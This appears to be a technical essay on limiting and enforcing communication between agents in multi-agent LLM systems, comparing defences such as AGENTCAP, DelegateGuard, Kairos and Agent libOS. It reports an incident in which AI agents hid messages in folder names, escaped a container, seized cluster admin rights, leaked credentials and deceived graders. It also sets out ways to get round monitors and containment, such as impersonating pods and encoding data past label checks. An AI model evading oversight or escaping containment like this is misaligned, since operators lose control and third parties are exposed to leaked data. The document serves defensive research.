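The results measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, so AGENTCAP's result there comes mostly from its checks on tool calls and their arguments. There is less evidence on delegation. In the researchers' own scenarios, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in another session. When there were no attacks, its checks lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by 7.2 percentage points.

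DelegateGuard's nine leaks all occurred in code review, where the permitted output was a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that a monitor that ignores the content and size of messages cannot prevent such leaks without also blocking harmless comments. It must treat two comments the same way if they have the same sender, declared labels, destination and everything else it checks.

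In a separate test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard on overall leaks. Capabilities had an advantage in ten more specific cases. In five, a worker tried to act after its task was cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten actions, while DelegateGuard blocked them. A careless initial grant can undo much of this protection. Adding one unnecessary outside address to the grant let 30 of 45 attacks through, even though the monitor worked as intended.

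CAPMAS currently gains little from its speed, because about 10 of the 10.8 seconds in a full test run were spent waiting for the language model. The system also still depends on the identity provider despite offline delegation, since each service checks the token with the provider before acting. This check makes immediate revocation possible. But all the tokens from one request share that request's number, so revoking the number stops every agent working on the request, not only the faulty one.

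CAPMAS also chooses the initial permissions automatically, using a small model to match the user's request with the permissions it probably needs. On a collection of more than 3,100 service functions, it found every necessary permission for about 91% of requests, so the rest would start without something they need. A wrong choice can't give an agent permissions the user lacks, but it can include ones the task doesn't require.

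Attenuation limits how much authority a parent agent can pass to its child, but a hijacked parent can still pass on the full amount. Veski and colleagues assume that the agents' own code passes tokens on correctly, and suggest having a network proxy do this when that assumption is unsafe. InterSAGE relies on an honest registry and on local software that an attacker can't compromise. Zou and colleagues present it as a framework and leave performance tests for later work.

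None of the four replaces the relay. AGENTCAP, for example, lets agents exchange messages even when they can't use each other's rights. DelegateGuard comes closest to enforcing a communication graph because it can treat other agents as destinations. But its subset rule covers only outgoing messages, so the relay must also limit who may send to a child. Read strictly, the rule would also stop Planner's helper from replying to Planner, because the helper may only message Planner's destinations, and those don't include Planner itself. The operator would have to add the links between parent and child as an exception.

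### Subagents that outlive their parent

A parent agent may finish, crash or lose its permissions while its children are still working. Many frameworks also put tasks in a queue, so a worker can start after somebody has cancelled the job that created it. DelegateGuard blocks such a worker's actions because it checks that every ancestor's grant is still active.

An orphan can keep a route open after an operator thinks the route is closed. Suppose the operator discovers an injection in Planner and removes all of Planner's links. Only three reachable pairs should remain among the other five original agents, all between Coder, Reviewer and Publisher. But if Planner's helper still has the links it received earlier, Reader and Records can both send messages through it to Coder, and nine pairs remain reachable. The earlier proof replaced the helper with Planner, which no longer works once Planner's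 links are gone. Whenever the relay removes a link from a parent, it must also remove the matching links from all of that parent's descendants.

Revoking an orphan's rights doesn't stop its process, which may still have confidential data in memory and open network connections. In Kubernetes, whether a new policy closes existing connections depends on the network plug-in. The platform should therefore revoke the credentials, close the connections, end the process and clear the queue.

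Ending every descendant can waste useful work, for example if Coder crashes when its five test runners are nearly finished. The platform could assign them to another parent, but it should then recalculate their links from the new parent's contacts. Otherwise, a child could combine the contacts of two parents, as the shared spelling helper did.

Expiry times are a backup for when a revocation fails to arrive. In AGENTCAP's sample policy for bank transfers, a token lasts 30 seconds and permits one call, so an orphan can't use it for long. Longer jobs would need repeated renewals, and a busy system might store verification results to save time. If a stored result is out of date, a service may accept an orphan's credential until the revocation reaches it.

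Someone also needs the authority to stop an orphaned agent. Cai and colleagues propose a default rule that gives this authority only to the agent's parent and the main agent. If the main agent crashes, its children have no parent or main agent left to stop them, so the platform must be able to do so.

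## Can agents gain new links by adding tools or changing the pipeline?

Suppose someone gives Coder write access to an issue tracker, a website where developers record bugs and discuss repairs. Reader already reads the tracker to follow bug reports from the public. The relay's list still has five links, but the tracker is now a sixth, because anything Coder writes there can reach Reader.

It raises the number of reachable pairs from 14 to 18. Records, Planner and Coder can now reach Reader, and Coder can reach Planner. A customer's address can travel from Records through Planner and Coder into the tracker, and from there to Reader, which can send it to any website. This can happen without an attack, because developers often paste the record that triggered a bug into their report, and Coder might do the same.

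A tool can become a link even if nobody meant agents to write to it. The shared service in the 2026 incident was meant to deliver software packages. Agents first left each other notes there as files. After OpenAI restricted the requests agents could make, they spelled out messages in folder names.

### Using the network and changing it

An agent changes the network when it creates a link or alters a rule, but not when it sends a message over a permitted link. To make such changes, it needs rights over the control plane, which is the set of interfaces for managing workloads, identities and policies. Organisations can easily grant these rights by accident because many of them look like ordinary working permissions.

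If Reader is allowed to create pods in the agents' namespace, the part of the Kubernetes cluster where all six agents run, it could start a pod labeled `agent: planner`. The network policies would treat this pod as Planner, so it could connect to Coder and accept connections from Records. Mutual TLS might not expose the impostor. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a new pod can run under any service account in its namespace, which is the identity the pod presents to the cluster. If Reader ran the pod under Planner's service account, a system that issues certificates by service account would give it Planner's certificate.

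The table lists some rights that amount to rights over the communication graph.

| Right | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Create pods in the agents' namespace | Start a pod with another agent's tag and identity |
| Edit a namespace's labels | Make its pods match a network rule written for other pods |
| Request tokens for service accounts | Act as another agent without starting a pod |
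| Assign roles without restriction | Give itself rights it doesn't hold |
| Change admission webhooks | Read or rewrite new objects before the cluster accepts them |
| Register tools | Join two agents through shared storage |
| Approve outside destinations | Open a route through an outside service |

A permission can allow more than its name suggests. In Kubernetes, permission to "get" a machine's proxy interface, which sounds read-only, lets its holder run commands in every pod on that machine. Those commands bypass the audit log and admission control.

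Admission rules are one way to withhold these rights. The Kubernetes API server checks each proposed change against them before accepting it. Podala Narasimha gives a sample rule that stops agents from changing workloads in their own namespace or in the control plane's. The sample covers only two types of workload, so an agent with permission to create a pod directly or edit a network policy could get around it. It also applies only to requests made under the agents' own identities, but in this design separate tool servers make the changes. The full architecture applies admission rules to the tool servers too. The simplest solution for the six agents is to grant them no rights over the cluster, since none of them needs any.

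Agents that do manage infrastructure can propose changes instead of making them. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent opens a pull request, a person reviews and merges it, and separate software applies the result. This design fails if agents control the later steps. The six agents already write, review and publish software. If the files that define their links went through the same pipeline, Coder could propose a link, Reviewer could approve it and Publisher could deploy it, without any of them sending a forbidden message. Those files need their own repository, a human reviewer and deployment credentials that no agent holds.

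The same design admits tools only from an approved registry. The gateway stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and quarantines the tool's server if the description changes. This catches a tool whose description becomes malicious after approval. It wouldn't detect a link between agents through the issue tracker, because the tool's description stays the same no matter who else reads the tracker. The registry should also record where each tool stores its data and who can read or write it.

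Having separate administrators manage cloud permissions adds another barrier. On the large cloud services, a setting ties each service account to permissions outside the cluster. Podala Narasimha recommends that a platform team own that setting, because an agent that can edit its own namespace might otherwise widen its cloud permissions.

OpenAI follows a similar principle in barring workloads from changing their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. The bar applies to services that an attacker has compromised. This matters because agents had gained administrator rights over the package service, and whoever administers a shared service can change whom it connects. OpenAI has described the purpose of the bar but not how it works. It is also adding control-plane monitoring across its research environment.

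### Scripts that tool checks miss

An agent with no control-plane rights may still reach a service that nobody registered as a tool. The tests by Li and colleagues showed that checks on named tools miss what an agent does through a shell. Coder could therefore post to the tracker from a script it wrote.

Lists of permitted commands have this weakness too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to allowing any program the agent can write. A person reviewing each command may also miss what it allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file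 contains to run.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to the edge of a small virtual machine that contains the whole agent. Tool calls and scripts both cross that edge as file operations or network requests, so the monitor treats them alike. This works without modifying the agent, which can be a closed commercial product.

Kairos refuses an effect if a fixed rule forbids it. Otherwise, it releases the effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the data may go to that destination. It defers all other effects.

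Deferral lets the agent continue before anyone has decided whether to allow its action. If Coder's script posts an issue to an unlisted tracker, Kairos holds the request and returns a stand-in reply. Changes to files go into a temporary copy. Before anything becomes irreversible, a judge reviews what the agent has done since and releases or refuses the held effects. The judge is a language model by default, but it can be a person. The judge can't override a fixed refusal, so an operator who wants a strict communication graph can write rules that refuse every destination outside the permitted links.

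The table compares Kairos with two other defences, Progent and CaMeL. Progent has a model write a policy from the task description, while CaMeL turns the task into a fixed program. AgentDyn is a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers the steps as it works.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
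|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

When an attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds to get past Kairos, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks mostly exploited tasks that required the agent to follow a document, because the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's.

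Kairos used 17.7% more tokens when there was no attack and 33.6% more under attack, and all the extra tokens went to the judge. The virtual machine's checks added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Holding effects can also make agents less successful, because later steps may depend on those effects. In AgentDyn's attacked tasks, agents kept 90% of their usual success rate after continuing past one held effect, but only 62% after two or more.

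These results don't test how Kairos works at its real boundary, which is the feature that matters most here. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter that still gave it each tool's name and arguments. At the real boundary it would receive only files and requests, and the judge would probably have to make more of the decisions. Kairos also recognises sensitive data by matching text, so an agent could get an address past that check by deliberately encoding it as numbers. A fixed rule against the destination would still block the transfer.

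Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, put the lower boundary inside the software that runs the agents. An agent there may load new skills, write its own tools, start child processes or save itself as a reusable image. These steps change what it can ask for, but they give it no new rights over existing resources. A tool the agent writes can reach the rest of the system only through a call to the runtime, which applies the same checks as for built-in tools. For a process *p* and a request *r*, the rule is

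admit(*p*, *r*) = live(*p*) ∧ capability(*p*, *r*) ∧ ceiling(*p*, *r*) ∧ approval(*p*, *r*) ∧ budget(*p*, *r*) ∧ primitive(*r*).

The process must be running and hold a capability for the request. The request must fall within any limit set for the task, and a fixed policy or a person must permit it. Enough budget must remain, and the request must use one of the runtime's own checked operations. All of these conditions must hold, so a person's approval can't replace a missing capability.

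Data leaving the system must also pass a label check against a list of destinations that only the operator controls. Coder could write a tool for the issue tracker, but the tool would have no effect until the operator registered the tracker and gave Coder a capability for it. The operator could also clear the tracker for ordinary data only, in which case each message containing personal data would need a separate release.

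Zhang tested the runtime with 33 scripted tasks, some of which tried to gain access through new tools, child processes and saved images. The runtime performed 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, and refused nothing that the rules allowed. With a simple wrapper around the tool calls, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. When Zhang switched off the rule that narrows a child process's rights, one unauthorised effect got through.

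The scripts show that the checks work for these cases, but not how hard it would be for a capable model to get around them. In 12 longer runs with a real model, the agent finished every task without breaking a rule. Zhang did not measure how much the runtime slows agents down. In a separate comparison of 15 pairs of runs, showing tools only when the agent needed them cut input tokens by about a third but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6.

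Because Agent libOS is not a sandbox, an ordinary interpreter that the operator permits can act with all the rights of the account it runs under. An organisation could run the whole system inside a virtual machine to contain actions the runtime fails to stop.

### When the task itself needs a new link

So far every new link has been unwanted. But a user might ask the six agents to fix the bugs reported on the tracker this week and answer each report there, which Coder can't do without access to the tracker.

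With a fixed allow-list, agents can't gain new links until an administrator changes the list. This predictability suits a pipeline that does the same work every day. For varied work it is laborious, because each new capability needs configuring, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out about sandboxes. Tests of Kairos give a rough idea of how much strict refusal can reduce task completion. When Hempel and colleagues had it refuse everything its policy couldn't approve, completion of AgentDojo tasks fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, while attack success hardly changed. That policy judged the sources of data as well as destinations, so a plain list of links might block less.

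Asking a person is more flexible, but people approve almost everything. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also attributes repeated approval to habit and pressure to deliver, not necessarily to trust.

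Anthropic's alternative, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, much better than the testers did. But if the model fails to block a request for a new link, that link could stay open for months.

An "always allow" button is a common way to reduce the number of prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises it for silently widening what the user trusts. If the button were used for a new link, a decision about one task would permanently change the graph. Podala Narasimha's approvals instead cover one exact call and expire.

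People reviewing an agent's requests catch more violations when they can see the consequences. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the bad requests. This fell to 32.5% with a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and to 24.2% with a sentence stating the combined consequence, linked to the relevant steps. Most of the improvement came from having the information at all, and the further drop with the sentence could be chance. Reviewers also took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

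This evidence suggests that instead of asking "Allow Coder to use the issue tracker?", it would be better to tell the approver that customer records could then reach an agent that contacts the web. But the sentence didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of those bad requests whether they saw the sentence or the log. New routes through a chain of agents also depend on several linked steps, so a person shouldn't have to work them out.

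### Policies written from the task

Progent has a model read the task description and write a policy that permits only what the task needs. The agent kept most of its usefulness on AgentDojo, where the request usually makes the necessary steps clear. It completed only 6.7% of tasks on AgentDyn, where the request doesn't make them clear. Progent can prompt a person to widen the policy during a task, but nobody was available to respond in these tests.

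Generated policies can also be too loose. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model writing policies in one attempt made mistakes in 62.5% of those meant to forbid something. It also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one, so a rule for "the assigned nurse" could become a rule for every nurse. This simple method was the study's baseline, so the figures don't describe the best available generator. The errors are hard to notice because the faulty policies are valid code and run normally.

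Human-written policies have similar problems. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) warns that even simple policies are hard to check. In its example, a model permits access to everything beginning with "project-" when the request covered only the folder "project-data".

A proof that a generated policy is correct would have to show that it makes the same decisions as the user's words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous and doesn't define terms such as "sensitive". The paper also points out that narrowing a formal policy never permits something it previously forbade. This suggests a safer use for generated policies. If *E* is the set of links an administrator has approved and *G* is the set a model proposes for a task, the relay can enforce

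*E* ∩ *G*.

A mistake in *G* may then stop the task, but it can't add a link. If the tracker isn't in *E*, it remains unavailable, and whether to admit a new link is still undecided.

### Computing what a new link would connect

Software can calculate the effect of a proposed link before anyone approves it. Let Up(*a*) be agent *a* and every agent that can reach it, and let Down(*b*) be agent *b* and every agent it can reach. After someone adds a link from *a* to *b*, the reachable pairs are the old ones plus every pair (*x*, *y*) with

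*x* ∈ Up(*a*), *y* ∈ Down(*b*) and *x* ≠ *y*.

For the tracker, *a* is Coder and *b* is Reader. Up(Coder) contains Coder, Planner, Reader and Records. Down(Reader) contains everyone except Records. These sets give 17 pairs of different agents, 13 of which were already reachable. The four new pairs include Records to Reader. If the organisation has listed that pair as forbidden, the software can block the change without human approval. Even with 1,000 agents, there are fewer than a million pairs to check.

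Network engineers already test changes in a similar way. VeriFlow, a research system from 2013, checks each new forwarding rule against conditions such as "these two machines must stay separate" before the rule takes effect. But tools of this kind usually follow packets, and a packet from Coder stops at the tracker, so they would find no route from Records to Reader. To check agents, engineers have to assume that each agent may pass on whatever it receives and that each tool may return whatever someone stored in it.

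Changes made at the same time can also create a link. One administrator might let Coder write to a new tracker that nobody else uses, while another lets Reader read it. If the software checks both requests against the old graph, each looks harmless, but together they create a link from Coder to Reader. The software has to check and apply each change before it checks the next.

Removing an agent's write permission doesn't remove the data it already wrote either. If Coder writes to the tracker on Monday and loses access that evening, Reader can still read the old issues on Tuesday. A calculation from Tuesday's permissions alone would miss this link. The software should keep counting Coder as a writer until somebody deletes what it wrote.

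A refused request can also be narrowed. To fix the reported bugs, Coder needs to read the tracker but not write to it. If Reader has no access to that tracker, or can only add reports to it, the number of reachable pairs stays at 14. A person can post the answers, or Publisher can post them after Reviewer checks them, as long as Reader can't read them. The software could accept this version automatically after confirming that it also doesn't bypass any agent that checks messages. It would ask a person only about changes that open new routes, and would list those routes. This should produce far fewer requests than ordinary permission prompts do and so reduce fatigue, although none of these studies tested the combination.

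The calculation can miss links if its list of what each agent can change and observe is incomplete. For OpenAI's package service, a list based on the agents' credentials would have shown that they could write files, but it would have missed the folder names unless someone had realised that package requests could create folders.

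## How far can outside enforcement be relied on as agents become more capable?

The agents in OpenAI's research environment passed messages through folder names, a route nobody had listed. More capable agents will probably find more such routes, and researchers disagree about how long outside restrictions can hold.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that outside enforcement can be relied on whatever the cause of an agent's misbehaviour, as long as the policy is right and no action avoids the monitor. The trusted computing base must also withstand attacks by the model itself, just as an operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

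OpenAI's August 2026 report on the incident advises organisations to assume that no single control is fully robust, and that models may find unknown flaws and attack the controls themselves. It recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal that cover prevention, detection and mitigation.

Ajeya Cotra of the independent evaluator METR, who helped investigate the incident at OpenAI's offices, is more pessimistic. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and that, if they have the same motives, they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes.

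These positions are closer than they sound. Cotra objects to relying on containment alone, and the position paper accepts that well-behaved models make defense easier. The two positions differ mainly on whether defenders can fix security holes faster than agents find them.

### Can defenders close the holes?

The position paper attributes the incident to poor implementation. The package service gave separate runs shared storage, and it could also send requests to any website for the agents, bypassing the limits on direct connections. The paper concludes that the incident doesn't prove containment ineffective. That is fair, but operators still have to spot such mistakes in advance, which the paper acknowledges is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

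Building enforcement from smaller components would help. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded from GPT 5.6-Cyber's repeated successes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking. The virtual machine had too much software to attack, and even running it with a display added more. OpenAI's package service accepted plug-ins, which agents used to run their own commands on it. A relay that only checks senders and receivers against a list needs neither a display nor plug-ins.

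A formal proof that such a relay never delivers a forbidden message would hold however capable the agents are, but they can still attack the parts of the system that the proof assumes work correctly. On July 19, for example, OpenAI's agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine it ran on. They could have tampered with a verified relay running on that machine.

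Better models help defenders too. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to test whether important security properties still hold, because people often open gaps by accident when they change a system. Defenders can also search their source code for serious holes before they deploy it, but an attacker needs only one that they missed.

As an alternative, Cotra calls for a science of model motivation and minimum standards, so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests. OpenAI's findings support her emphasis on motives. Forbidden probing became more frequent during one training run for the model mainly responsible for the incident, and it was sometimes rewarded. Impossible tasks also played a part. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

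OpenAI is now adding training against such behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure also fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product. But if 600 of 1,200 agents would otherwise have attacked, a 100-fold reduction would still leave six attackers. A single agent can do a lot of damage when others can build on its work. On July 10, for example, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for the others.

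Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with the models' capabilities and access. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Enforcement can therefore protect less over time, even if no agent breaks it, because organisations choose to give agents more access.

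### Why layers fail together

The usual response to imperfect controls is defence in depth, or using several protections so that the system stays safe if some fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the standard rule for estimating its benefit, which is to multiply the probabilities that each layer misses an attack, and to correct the result when the layers aren't independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same problem for AI safety techniques, which may share failure modes.

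Suppose three layers protect the six agents: network rules, a relay and a label check. An attack has a 1% chance of getting past each layer. If the layers fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million.

Now suppose one administrator manages all three layers, and one attack in 1,000 captures that administrator's credentials. Call this probability *c*. For each layer to keep its overall failure rate of 1%, its failure rate in all other attacks, *q*, must be about 0.9%. The probability that all three fail is then

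*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>3</sup> = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.001.

The total risk is one in 1,000, a thousand times the first estimate, although a test of any single layer would still find a 1% failure rate. Adding a fourth layer under the same administrator would barely reduce the total risk, but making the credentials ten times harder to capture would cut it almost tenfold.

The layers could share more than an administrator. All three might rely on the same certificate service to identify Planner, or run on the same Linux kernel. They might also read the five links from one file, so a wrong entry would open the same link in every layer. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. In the six-agent system, such rights would let an attacker rewrite the network policies and replace the relay. OpenAI's new layers of network control, one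 at the sandbox and one across the cluster, are independent only if no single account or service can change both.

Language models make especially poor independent layers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Other research it cites found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Using different vendors' models for Coder and Reviewer should therefore help less than it appears to, and the benefit may shrink over time. An ordinary program that runs fixed tests is a more independent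 check.

OpenAI's timeline suggests that agents can often get past several independent controls one at a time, although OpenAI argues that they must get past all of them simultaneously. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. It then tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. The agent kept its control of the machine and got around the network controls through the package service.

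Agents that can keep each gain while they work on the next layer will break through much sooner on average, even if the layers have no common cause of failure. Suppose agents have a 1% chance each day of breaking any one layer. If all three layers had to fail on the same day, breaking through would take an average of a million days, or about 2,700 years. If agents can keep each gain, it would take an average of 300 days.

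Detection restores the benefit of multiple layers only if someone acts on it and removes what the agents gained. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 19, agents from a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access.

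OpenAI now monitors the models' written reasoning more widely and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a serious problem within the next 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What segmentation and labels can't observe

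Segmentation and labels can't check what a permitted message means. For example, Planner might send Coder a message that has the right sender, format and labels but tells it to use an outdated encryption library. An operator may want a rule against weakening the website's security, but the monitor can't recognise that this message breaks it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between the terms of a policy and what a system can check.

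Permitted tools have the same problem. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which part of a booking system it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. More detailed permissions can fix that case because a reservation has a recorded owner, but they can't be used to check whether a paragraph of advice is honest.

Both methods also miss reasoning inside a single agent's context. If Coder decides by itself to add a security flaw, nothing crosses a link until it sends the finished code. Combining agents can hide more. If one agent did the jobs of both Reader and Records, it could combine web instructions with customer data without sending a message.

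Monitoring written reasoning can catch some of this. OpenAI found that its agents openly discussed their attempts to deceive the evaluation's graders. But this method works only if agents keep writing down their plans, and OpenAI's monitoring doesn't give the kind of guarantee a fixed list of links can.

Agents can also behave alike without exchanging anything. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. During the incident, a second agent independently gained the same control over its virtual machine on the same day as the first. If Coder and Reviewer run the same model, both may consider the same insecure shortcut acceptable, so Reviewer approves it without any collusion. Removing links between them can't prevent this. Similar behavior also complicates investigations, because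 agents that converge on the same plan may have a hidden channel or may have received similar inputs.

### Does limiting links slow the spread?

In most experiments on this question, the test software delivered messages along preset routes, and no agent tried to find another. The results therefore estimate what a perfectly enforced communication graph could achieve, but they don't show whether agents could bypass the enforcement.

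In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim, an outdated notice about a data source, in six multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, including some with an agent assigned to review the work, every agent eventually adopted the claim. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, a claim planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. For the same reason, Planner deserves the most protection in the six-agent system.

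Their mathematical model predicts that a false claim will grow at first if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

Here *β* is the chance that one agent's message makes another adopt the claim, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim in each round. *ρ*(*A*), the spectral radius, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It rises as agents have more ways to send a claim around in loops. Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025 for frameworks in which every agent could message every other.

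Applying these values to the six agents gives an idea of how much removing links would help:

| Graph | *ρ*(*A*) | *βρ*(*A*) | Does the model predict growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 links | 5 | 1.85 | Yes |
| Five links, with free-text replies | 1.9 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Five one-way links | 0 | 0 | No |

Removing two-thirds of the links isn't enough if the remaining links carry replies, because agents can keep repeating a false claim to each other. One-way links prevent this, but a false claim from Planner can still pass once through Coder and Reviewer to Publisher. Xie and colleagues present the formula as a rough guide, and *β* and *δ* would differ in another system.

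*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern for unsupported claims. It estimated a reproduction number, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes a claim. A claim tends to die out when this number is below 1. The estimate was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected agents.

The choice of model can affect leakage more than how the agents are linked. When Liu and colleagues tested how much private data agents leaked, six Llama-3.1-70B agents leaked 25.3% of details when all were linked to each other and 13.0% when linked in a chain. GPT-4o agents leaked only 4.5% even when all were linked. Both models are old, but these results support Cotra's view that agents' behaviour deserves as much attention as their surroundings.

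Xie and colleagues also compared defences that operate while the agents work. One of these, a guard that permits only approved routes between agents, is the closest to an enforced communication graph, although it runs in the application layer, not the network. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three versions of the attack.

| Defence | Final outputs without the false claim | Usable outputs without the false claim |
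|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 32% |
| A guardrail checks whole messages | 79% | 11% |
| A guard permits only approved routes | 76% | 16% |
| Individual claims checked, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% |
| Individual claims checked, strictest setting | 94% | 93% |

The route guard often avoided the false claim but failed to produce a usable result. Checking individual claims worked better because it could remove the false one and let the rest of the message through. The researchers designed that method themselves, and it relies on language models, which puts models back into the trusted computing base. It also needs to be able to block. In a separate test without blocking or rollback, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

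There is less evidence on limits enforced by infrastructure, but it is encouraging. *AgentWorm* (2026) found that running agents' tools in temporary sandboxes completely stopped a self-spreading attack, while restricting which commands could run did not stop it from spreading. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack needed both a writable permanent configuration and communication between agents. The sandbox removed the first by keeping hostile text out of an agent's permanent files, so the result supports isolating storage more than removing links. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, likewise treats shared memory as a separate risk because poisoned memory is hard to undo.

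Wu and colleagues tested enforced network separation. In the default setup of one popular tool for testing coding agents, two supposedly separate containers joined the same network, and one could read data from the other. Turning off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. Another tool gave each run its own network, which also blocked the transfer. These tests involved no language models, so they measured whether data could cross but not what an agent would do with it.

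In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues gave agents an unfinished harmful task and told them to continue. Across four model setups, agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% during normal work. They were also more likely to carry it out than when asked for it directly. Blocking the transfer of unfinished tasks can therefore matter a great deal, even when agents rarely start harmful ones themselves.

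These rates give a rough idea of how much protection a chain offers. Hostile text from Reader must influence Planner, Coder, Reviewer and Publisher in turn. If each agent adopts it with a probability of 40%, the text gets through all four steps about 2.6% of the time (0.4<sup>4</sup>). At 95%, it gets through about 81% of the time. The real figures could be quite different, because the experiment measured harmful actions rather than whether agents passed instructions on, and four copies of one model wouldn't fail independently. Wu and colleagues did not demonstrate text spreading through a complete chain.

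Links between agents are harder to limit when the agents belong to different people. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that email, Slack and shared documents could carry instructions between personal agents, as the package service did between OpenAI's sandboxes.
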